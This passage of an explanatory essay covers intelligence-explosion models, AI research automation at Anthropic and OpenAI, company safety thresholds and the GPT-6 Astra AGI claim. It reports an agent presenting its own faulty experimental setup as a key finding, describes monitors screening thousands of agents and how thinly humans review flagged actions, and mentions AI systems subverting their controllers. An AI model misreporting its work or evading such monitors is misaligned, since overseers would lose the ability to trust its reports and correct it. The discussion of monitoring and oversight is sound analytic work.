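The equation already allows for this, since ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero. An explosion can still happen if the workforce grows fast enough to compensate. The objection therefore holds only if the difficulty of research grows faster than the supply of AI researchers. That may be true, but the history of hardware doesn't show it, because the number of human engineers didn't double each time chips became twice as good. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate from past data that r for computer hardware is about 5, counting spending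 on equipment as well as labour. Although chip research got much harder, each doubling of input still produced several doublings of output.

There is also some doubt that ideas get harder to find in general. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the possibility that research gets harder within each product line but not across the economy as a whole. When a product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs replace it with a new one that is easier to improve. Something similar may happen in AI, where researchers who find pretraining hard to improve can move on to methods that get models to reason for longer. Estimates of β based on a single technique could then be too high.

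### Computing power

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu asked whether more research labour can make up for a fixed amount of computing power. Their answer depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is 0, more labour is useless without more computing power, and vice versa. When σ is above 1, companies can replace one with the other fairly easily.

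If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still r above 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed number of chips limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed staff of human researchers could then have caused an explosion too.

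The estimate of σ comes from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek divided their spending between computing power and researchers from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. The more a company shifts towards computing power in response, the easier it must be to substitute one for the other. The 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, give an estimate of σ = 2.58. On this estimate, a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

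The second estimate used the same data but counted experiments near the size of the largest current models instead of raw computing power. As models grew, the price of these experiments rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that they had no good alternative. The resulting σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments cannot replace each other at all.

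So two reasonable readings of one small data set give opposite answers, and the data have serious gaps. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI used a third as much computing power for research as for training in 2024, and they had to apply that fraction to every company in every year. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is fragile too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, when they changed how they calculated the price of computing power.

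The disagreement is about which experiments matter. If software gets ten times more efficient, a company can test an idea on a model of a given ability for a tenth of the cost. Eth and Davidson imagine researchers one day training a system like GPT-3 on a laptop. But the company will use the same gain to improve its best model, and an idea that works in the laptop model may fail in the new one. If researchers have to test on frontier models, the number of tests they can afford stays the same.

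If AI systems became better than people at drawing conclusions from small experiments, they could run more useful tests on the same chips. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. Nobody knows how much could be gained this way, and Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on computing power only as "mixed".

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, treats the computing power for running AI researchers and for training new models as possible bottlenecks, each separate from the computing power for experiments. A company that used all its chips to run more automated researchers would have none left to train the models they designed.

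### Data and tasks that resist automation

Chan and colleagues leave data out of their equation, although models need it to learn. They expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. Developers have partly worked around this shortage in mathematics and programming. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and the model learns from the successes. AI research suits this method well, since an AI system can change training code and measure whether the result improved.

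Biology is harder because its feedback comes from cells and patients and is slow, expensive and noisy. A shortage of data may therefore hold back progress in other subjects while still allowing AI research to accelerate, which would be a route to an explosion without AGI.

Tasks that AI can't do at all are a different problem. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours and AI reduces 90 of them to almost nothing. The project still takes ten hours of human work, so it can never be more than ten times as fast, no matter how good AI becomes at the rest. But if the human part shrinks to five hours and then to two, the limit rises to twenty times and then to fifty. The key factor is therefore how fast people's remaining share of the work disappears.

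Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a similar result for a whole economy. In their model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together overcome diminishing returns. In one simulation, AI fully automates software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches infinity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

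In the simulation, an explosion can happen despite a few stubborn tasks. The simulation can't predict which tasks will be stubborn, and Chan and colleagues say that nobody has good data on that. The six years also depend on help from other sectors, so they don't measure how strong the software loop is by itself.

### Slow steps and vertical lines

Training is probably the most important slow step in AI research. Large training runs can take three months or more. In the worked example, the third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth takes about two weeks, so the doublings soon become shorter than the training runs that are supposed to produce them.

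This is possible because one new model might be several doublings better than the last, and developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. They can also use efficiency gains to train models faster. In Eth and Davidson's example, a company could use a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency to train a system with ten times the effective computing power in a third of the time.

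The philosopher Toby Ord worked out what happens if there is a limit to such savings. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he points out that the usual equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped with the next, but in practice gains come in steps. He calls the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes the "generation time".

Ord proves that AI ability can rise to infinity by a fixed date only if generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, and the improvements add up without limit. Yudkowsky's example meets the first condition because each generation takes half as long as the last. The second can hold even if each improvement is smaller than the one before. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, even a single second, ability can't reach infinity by any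 fixed date, however large the improvements are.

Adding a three-month step to the worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose no gain helps with research until the next model is ready, and progress during each three-month step stays at the speed the equation gives at the start of that step. After eighteen months, the software is about 18 times as good as at the beginning, compared with about 1,900 times under the continuous equation. The continuous equation reaches infinity a month later, while the stepwise version reaches about 109 times after two years.

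Progress still accelerates in the stepwise version, with software improving by 40% in the first three months and by about 170% in the last three. Ord calls this growth super-exponential because the percentage rate keeps rising, and he thinks it is much more likely than growth towards infinity. He expects the generation time to fall towards some minimum, after which progress might continue at a very fast but steady percentage rate before levelling off.

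Faster AI research could be a practical concern even if progress never became infinite. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster and nothing else changed, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old human pace. The curve would keep its shape and have no asymptote.

His result affects what a regulator should measure. Rising growth rates over several months are some evidence of an explosion, but they can't show how far it will go. Ord suggests companies might have to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and training by trial and error with checkable answers.

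### Beyond software

A weak software loop would not rule out an explosion, because AI could also improve chips and build more of them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* uses the three feedback loops to define a software explosion, an "AI-technology" explosion that adds chip research, and a "full-stack" explosion that also adds building and running factories. The chances in this table assume that AI has fully automated the relevant work and that regulation, war or other human decisions don't interfere.

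| Type of explosion | Work that AI must take over | Slowest step | Rough chance that progress accelerates | Possible gain in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training models: months | 50% | 10¹² |
| AI-technology | AI and chip research | Making new chips: many months | 75% | 10¹⁸ |
| Full-stack | AI and chip research, and all work in chip production | Building factories: years | 90% | 10²³ |

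The chances rise because the r values of the loops add up. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate an r of about 4 for chip technology. They reach this by adjusting the historical figure for the share of human thinking in hardware research, for the extra ability of models trained on better chips, and for researchers having already found the easiest improvements. They then lower the estimate because experts think current chip designs are approaching fundamental limits, but they still expect r to be comfortably above 1. For chip production, they argue that if twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, output doubles with input, and any improvement in robot design raises output further.

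These numbers are educated guesses, and the last column is especially uncertain. But if 10¹² is even roughly right, software has room for about 40 doublings. Chan and colleagues' example uses only nine, so progress could become ten times faster long before it reached physical limits.

The full-stack explosion is the most likely to accelerate eventually, but it would start slowly, and people would see the factories being built. A software explosion could happen inside a company's existing data centres. Forethought also describes a mixed case, in which software improves about a thousandfold before its progress slows, and a slower explosion based on chips and factories follows.

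### AGI in the model

No term in the equation stands for AGI. A is the quality of software, E is research labour, and the other letters are constants. The equation does not change at some value of A where a system becomes generally intelligent. If A measures efficiency, software could become 512 times better without learning to do anything new, because the same AI researchers would need less computing power to run. Ord therefore calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. He adds that even unlimited computing power might not make current kinds of AI system good at tasks with no automatic way to check the answer.

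Full automation, which the equation assumes from the start, is the part of the model closest to AGI. It means that AI can do everything AI researchers do, including writing code, choosing which questions are worth asking, noticing that a surprising result is a bug, and deciding when to abandon a project. Eth and Davidson describe such a system as one that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company.

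A months-long project also requires some way of remembering what has already failed, although a system might rely on good notes instead of long-term memory. An AI that met this standard would probably do well on most of the reasoning, mathematics and writing in a broad AGI test.

An AI that speeds up AI research could still fall short of AGI, like the "Recursive AI" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Eth and Davidson call the AI researchers in their toy model "AGIs", but these AGIs only have to write papers about AI. The other types of explosion require more. For a full-stack explosion, machines would have to run mines and construction sites, while most definitions of AGI leave out physical work.

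Full automation may also be the wrong place to start. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects that Chan and colleagues combine in A. Better technology lets AI do more research with the same computing power, and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. These tasks depend on each other, so a million more efficient copies of an AI are of limited use if they are all waiting for the same human decision. Suppose people have to do 20% of the tasks, and each 1% improvement in technology reduces that share by half a percent. One doubling of the technology brings the share down to about 14%, a second brings it to 10%, and further doublings bring it closer to zero without ever reaching it.

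On that view, AI progress could speed up a great deal before full automation, let alone AGI. Chan and colleagues think AI's contribution to research hasn't yet reached the level needed for an explosion but is probably getting close. Their seventeen months begin only when no tasks are left for humans, and the equation can't be used to predict when that will happen.

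## How far Anthropic and OpenAI have automated their own research

No company claims to have fully automated its AI research, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their research AI now does. Both describe AI doing much of the coding and experimental work, while people decide what to study and whether to believe the results.

### Code at Anthropic

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs by itself. Anthropic considers 80% a conservative estimate, because its records miss some of Claude's work and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines.

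The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures lines of code and not their quality. When code takes less effort to produce, engineers also write it for less important things. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic presents this as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the fixes were useful but didn't save the company four years of planned work.

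In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, the company's newest model at the time, as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had doubts about such surveys when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It cited its own studies, which show how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

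### The work that Claude leads

Code is only part of research, so in September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does everything without a person involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads" the work, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

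Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of it was at AL5, which would require an AI system to find a problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and put it into use.

Claude's ability probably improved less suddenly than the rise from under 1% to 26% suggests. If Claude had been getting steadily better at a large group of similar tasks, all of them would have counted as AL3 while it still needed close direction. A modest further improvement could then have moved most of them to AL4 within a few months.

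The ratings have weaknesses too. Anthropic's models made them from internal records such as Slack messages. A model might give too much credit to work that resembles its own, and written records may miss conversations in which researchers decided what a project was about. Outsiders would have to rate a sample of the same work to find out how much either problem affects the ratings.

The 26% figure also doesn't measure speed. If the index measured shares of working time, and the work Claude leads took people no time while the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because supervision takes time and experiments still need chips.

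### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The company uses this term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

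OpenAI doesn't specify how well an AI must perform to count as an intern, so the claim is hard to check directly. The supporting figures mostly show how much its researchers use AI agents, which are systems that work through tasks in many steps. By mid-August, the median researcher by usage was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day at OpenAI's public prices. For every eight-hour day of human work, the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work. But an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to this total as one that solves the problem. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

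The success rates, which are more informative, generally rose between January and July 2026 on tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That fits the intern label, since human interns also need help, but it falls short of completing a delegated project without help.

OpenAI also classified the agents' work using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks, which has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agent use grew in every phase between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring experiments. One team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because agents now solve so many of these problems.

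By OpenAI's count, high-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens the agents wrote. This suggests that people still set the direction, as OpenAI says they do, but token counts aren't very good at detecting a change. A decision to abandon a research programme may take one sentence, while the code for a failed experiment takes thousands of lines, so agents could take over a good deal of planning before it made up a large share of tokens.

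### Two research questions without an answer key

Outside researchers have tested the planning more directly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two research papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, but not yet published. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when an AI model that works with tables is receiving data unlike its training data.

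The agent for each question ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, computing power for experiments, and access to the web. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference, and it couldn't find the answers online. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results. They were unusually expert judges because they had spent months on the same questions.

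Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The choice of data and experiments was judged unprincipled, the conclusions unsupported and the writing nearly impenetrable.

The engineering went much better. The agents read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, except with one bug in the software that connected them to their tools. Before the test, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses were also good, and resembled the ideas the human authors had started with.

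The agents went wrong after their first ideas failed. The agent working on tables rejected all six approaches it considered within fourteen hours, based on small experiments. It spent the remaining 110 hours or so arguing that no such detector could work, a conclusion one of the original authors called "a huge leap". The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

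Both agents could also send drafts to AI reviewers. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again. They also finished with more than half their model budget unspent, forgot instructions they had acknowledged, and submitted papers longer than the conference allows.

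The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to produce a paper, so they could not answer "we don't know yet." They had six days, much less than the months the original authors took, but they left so much unused that a longer deadline probably wouldn't have saved the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team already considered imminent runaway self-improvement unlikely.

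The researchers repeated the test on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent found a better dataset, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days and its result had similar weaknesses. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. The results are therefore good evidence about mid-2026 systems with general-purpose tools, but weaker evidence about what the companies could do internally with their best models.

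It also shows why agent workdays are a poor measure of research. One agent running around the clock for six days completes eighteen eight-hour workdays, but in this case it produced a paper that was rejected.

### Whether progress has sped up

Automation matters for a capability explosion only if it speeds up AI progress. Anthropic has reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress that it could attribute to AI. This is consistent with an eightfold increase in code if most of the extra code is of modest value, or if researchers who code faster then have to wait for computing power.

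Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the eightfold code figure to estimate the effect on researchers' output. He finds that if each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output in every standard economic model he tried. He says that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other human did. The assumption about quality is the weak point, since Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure overstates productivity.

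Even if Kwa is right, Anthropic's progress may not have doubled, because twice the research effort may bring less than twice the progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd draws on a wider range of evidence and reaches a similar position. He thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

Other readings are more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam read OpenAI's chart of performance on real research tasks as flat. A flat result is hard to interpret, though, because researchers may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI does not yet contribute enough to research for the feedback loop to sustain itself.

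There are signs of faster progress outside the companies. Anthropic notes that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a person, used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. The speedup may come partly from AI helping with research, but it may also come from larger investments in chips and training, in which case it wouldn't count towards an explosion.

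The evidence up to late 2026 supports extensive automation and some acceleration of AI research, but not an explosion. It is also a reason to be careful with thresholds based on full automation. METR's review criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI had automated all of it.

### Does automating AI research require AGI?

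The AI researchers interviewed for Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most of them also predicted that AI able to pass the existing engineering tests would significantly accelerate research. On that view, AI could speed up research this much while still being poor at much of what a researcher does.

The best results come from tasks with a score. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make that code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedups depend on how inefficient the original code was, so they don't predict savings in real training.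 The comparison with people is still fair because they worked on the same task, and it shows that a system can be far better than an expert at this task while failing at many others.

A more ambitious experiment tested how well a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

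Anthropic describes this as an open-ended research project that Claude ran from beginning to end. Kirgis and colleagues list the same experiment among tasks that a program can score automatically. Both descriptions are reasonable. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, so the agents could always tell whether they were making progress. The agents that tried to write conference papers had no such score. They received criticism from reviewers but didn't know how to use it.

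The dispute is largely about how much of AI research produces results that can be scored. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental: researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. It also says that major new ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart. If that is right, AI could greatly speed up research by letting each person direct far more work, even if it never acquired good research taste, the ability to judge which problems matter and when an approach has reached a dead end.

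Kirgis and colleagues accept that this is possible. They say nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving well-specified measures. They could still be right that open-ended research is essential, because someone has to choose the measures, and poor choices waste computing power. If an agent needs twenty large experiments to find something that a good researcher would find in two, the company needs ten times as much computing power. Good judgment about which experiments to run therefore matters more when computing power is scarce, which is also when it would be hardest to replace that judgment with more agents.

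Anthropic has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. It took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's answer better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

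These numbers overstate the models' ability because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people had made mistakes. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had already made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The test also covers single steps, while the agents in the conference test failed on projects that ran for days. Those agents could propose a sensible next experiment but didn't notice that the project as a whole wasn't making progress.

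Research judgement may be a general skill, or a narrow one that AI systems can learn from feedback, as they learned programming. If the AI reviewers that rejected every draft can tell good research from bad, companies could train agents to satisfy them. But every draft in the test was bad, so it is unclear whether the reviewers recognise quality or would reject any draft.

Several of the failures seem likely to affect other kinds of work too. Losing track of a deadline, forgetting instructions and refusing to abandon a bad plan would also ruin a legal case or a building project. A system that stopped making these mistakes would be better at almost any long job, and so closer to AGI on most definitions.

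Full automation of AI research probably requires some of the hardest parts of AGI, particularly good judgement over long periods, but not its whole breadth. A large acceleration of research requires less. Companies have already automated much of the engineering with systems that can't plan a six-day project, and they could automate much more before those systems qualify as AGI.

Researchers also disagree about whether an AI system that did all AI research would quickly become good at everything else. The data shortages described in the previous section might prevent it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish between broad and narrow AI capabilities, and consider what would follow if only the narrow ones improved faster. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks systems that can automate AI research would have skills that also apply to the rest of science, and that robotics might soon follow.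 But it accepts that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

### Thresholds in the companies' safety rules

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. All three include AI research, and the table gives the thresholds in their 2025 versions.

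| Company | Thresholds based on ability | Thresholds based on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | AI can dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute |
| OpenAI | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant; at the higher level, it is a superhuman research scientist | AI brings a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months |
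| Google DeepMind | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past |

None of these thresholds uses AGI as a trigger. A system could cross any of them without being able to do most human jobs, and one as capable as a median adult might cross none. The companies set thresholds for the rate of progress as well as for what a system can do. In practice, then, they already treat accelerating research as a danger separate from AGI.

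Applying a threshold to one model may do little to slow research. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary signs that its new model, Astra, might have critical abilities in computer security, and moved it to a more secure environment. OpenAI reports that in the following week its researchers used 59% less computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models. But they used 17% more on other models, which offset about 85% of the reduction. The restriction may have worked well against the risk from Astra itself, but a government that wanted to slow AI research as a whole would have to limit the total computing power used across all models.

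### How much people can still check

Anthropic reports that its engineers already produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, and that staff have more new ideas, projects and tools than the company can pursue. In response, it has an automated reviewer read proposed changes before they enter the codebase. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website. One employee described days when everything breaks and they realise that they no longer know what they have been doing.

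The agents themselves are harder to supervise than their code. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system checked the records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a person.

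Reading all 100,000 records for ten minutes each would take more than 400 full-time staff. The monitoring system passes Simon's test from the first section because it takes in far more than it puts out. But it only helps if it picks the right 50 cases, and to check that, people would have to examine a random sample of the records it dismissed as well as the 50.

None of this required AGI or a capability explosion. Anthropic became overloaded because AI reduced the work in some steps much more than in others, and checking still took a lot of work.

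### What outsiders can see

*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Recent transparency laws don't focus on automated AI research. Companies can also choose which figures to release to impress investors or reassure a regulator.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes a wider set of measures, because results on capability tests may not reflect what happens in real research. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than to staff. That share should rise if AI is replacing researchers, but it would also rise if companies ran larger experiments. Another is how researchers divide their time. A shift from writing code to checking it would show that AI had taken over some of the work, and less time spent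 choosing experiments would suggest that AI was taking over judgement too.

The proposal also covers incidents in which AI systems subvert the people or rules controlling them, and whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety. Anthropic has published data on the second for a sample week in July 2026, when safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. A single week can't show a trend, but publishing the same figures every few months could show whether safety work was keeping up with capabilities work.

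Access to a company's confidential evidence helps outsiders judge how far it has automated its research, but only to a degree. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see confidential evidence and kept the right to remove it from the published version. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. This is a sensible precaution against a capability explosion elsewhere, but it leaves the public unable to check whether one is starting at Anthropic. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about it, so access alone doesn't answer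 the question either.

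## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." If Astra was AGI, and AGI sets off a capability explosion, AI progress should have sped up sharply afterwards.

### The claim and its critics

OpenAI did not make the claim as a company. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to judge whether Astra qualified. Siegler notes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might one day see Astra as the model that marked its arrival. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September.

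Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports the exchange and then criticizes Marcus. He helped develop the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published, but he now argues from ten requirements that he named in a bet, and Forrester thinks several of them describe something closer to superintelligence. The criticism has some merit, since no model can meet a standard that rises with each release, but it doesn't support Huang's claim, because he gave no standard.

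In *On Progress Toward AGI*, the forum user gleem quotes Marcus's first reaction to Astra itself, which was that the model looked like a genuine advance. Marcus also felt vindicated, because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra appeared to build them.

The Spanish AI pioneer López de Mántaras, in *Reacción a "OpenAI's new Astra model"*, called the talk of AGI a marketing strategy to attract investment. He may be right, but a commercial motive doesn't make the claim false.

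### One model, two scores

Much of the excitement came from ARC-AGI-3, a test the ARC Prize Foundation built to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar situations. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. The foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not chosen for skill at puzzles, and people can solve every game. The foundation also counts how many actions a player needs, because a system that presses buttons at random for long enough may find the answer without learning much.

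ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two "harnesses", the programs that connect the model to the game. The rows show how much reasoning the testers allowed the model to do.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

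The harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one request to the next. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for the purpose. Good notes help a great deal, but a model that has only its notes may still repeat some of its earlier work.

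TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The 99.9% run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run with the Standard harness. So most of the 37-point gap probably came from Astra losing track of things it had already worked out, rather than failing to understand the games.

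Which score is fairer depends on what we want to know. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But the human players remembered their reasoning between moves, so the adapter seems closer to how people took the test. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which is hard to explain as brute force.

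Many reports, including TNW's own, mix the two scores by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol got its score on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about an eightfold improvement.

ARC Prize considers Astra a major step but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's games cover a narrow part of that. Their rules never change, every game has a definite end, and none resembles running a school or settling a dispute between neighbours. The foundation already held this position before a model did well, having said at the test's launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Australian Computer Society that the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and that there may never be a single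 test for something general.

### Astra at the office

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so a better test of Astra on the company's own terms is whether it can do a job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results against the standard they would apply to a colleague. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

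While running a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set the limit on their output too low, and 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models can do. If a researcher can't tell a discovery from a faulty setup, somebody has to check every result, which limits how much research people can delegate.

The result counts against Astra under the charter's definition of AGI, but less clearly under others. Hendrycks and colleagues require only that an AGI match a well-educated adult, and most such adults would also fail to meet Epoch's standard in their first week. Epoch's staff also dropped one task, a basic chart-making exercise, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and they now partly automate that step in their own work.

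Newer models haven't settled whether AGI has arrived. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's employee standard. In the same month Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, judged Fable 5.2 by a looser definition of AGI, an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. That definition excludes physical work and most actual jobs, which are only partly done on a computer. He still concluded, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, that the model was only "almost" there, because it falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks.

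Astra was probably not AGI by the more demanding definitions. A case for calling it AGI by a definition based on the median adult would need evidence from far more than one family of games.

### The rate of progress before and after

Even if Brockman was right, we need a measure that covers several years to see whether progress sped up. A single test can't provide this once models reach the top score, so Epoch AI introduced its Capabilities Index (ECI). The index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and combines at least four results for each model. It estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, which puts old and new models on the same scale even if they were run on few of the same benchmarks. Epoch fixed the scale by giving GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150.

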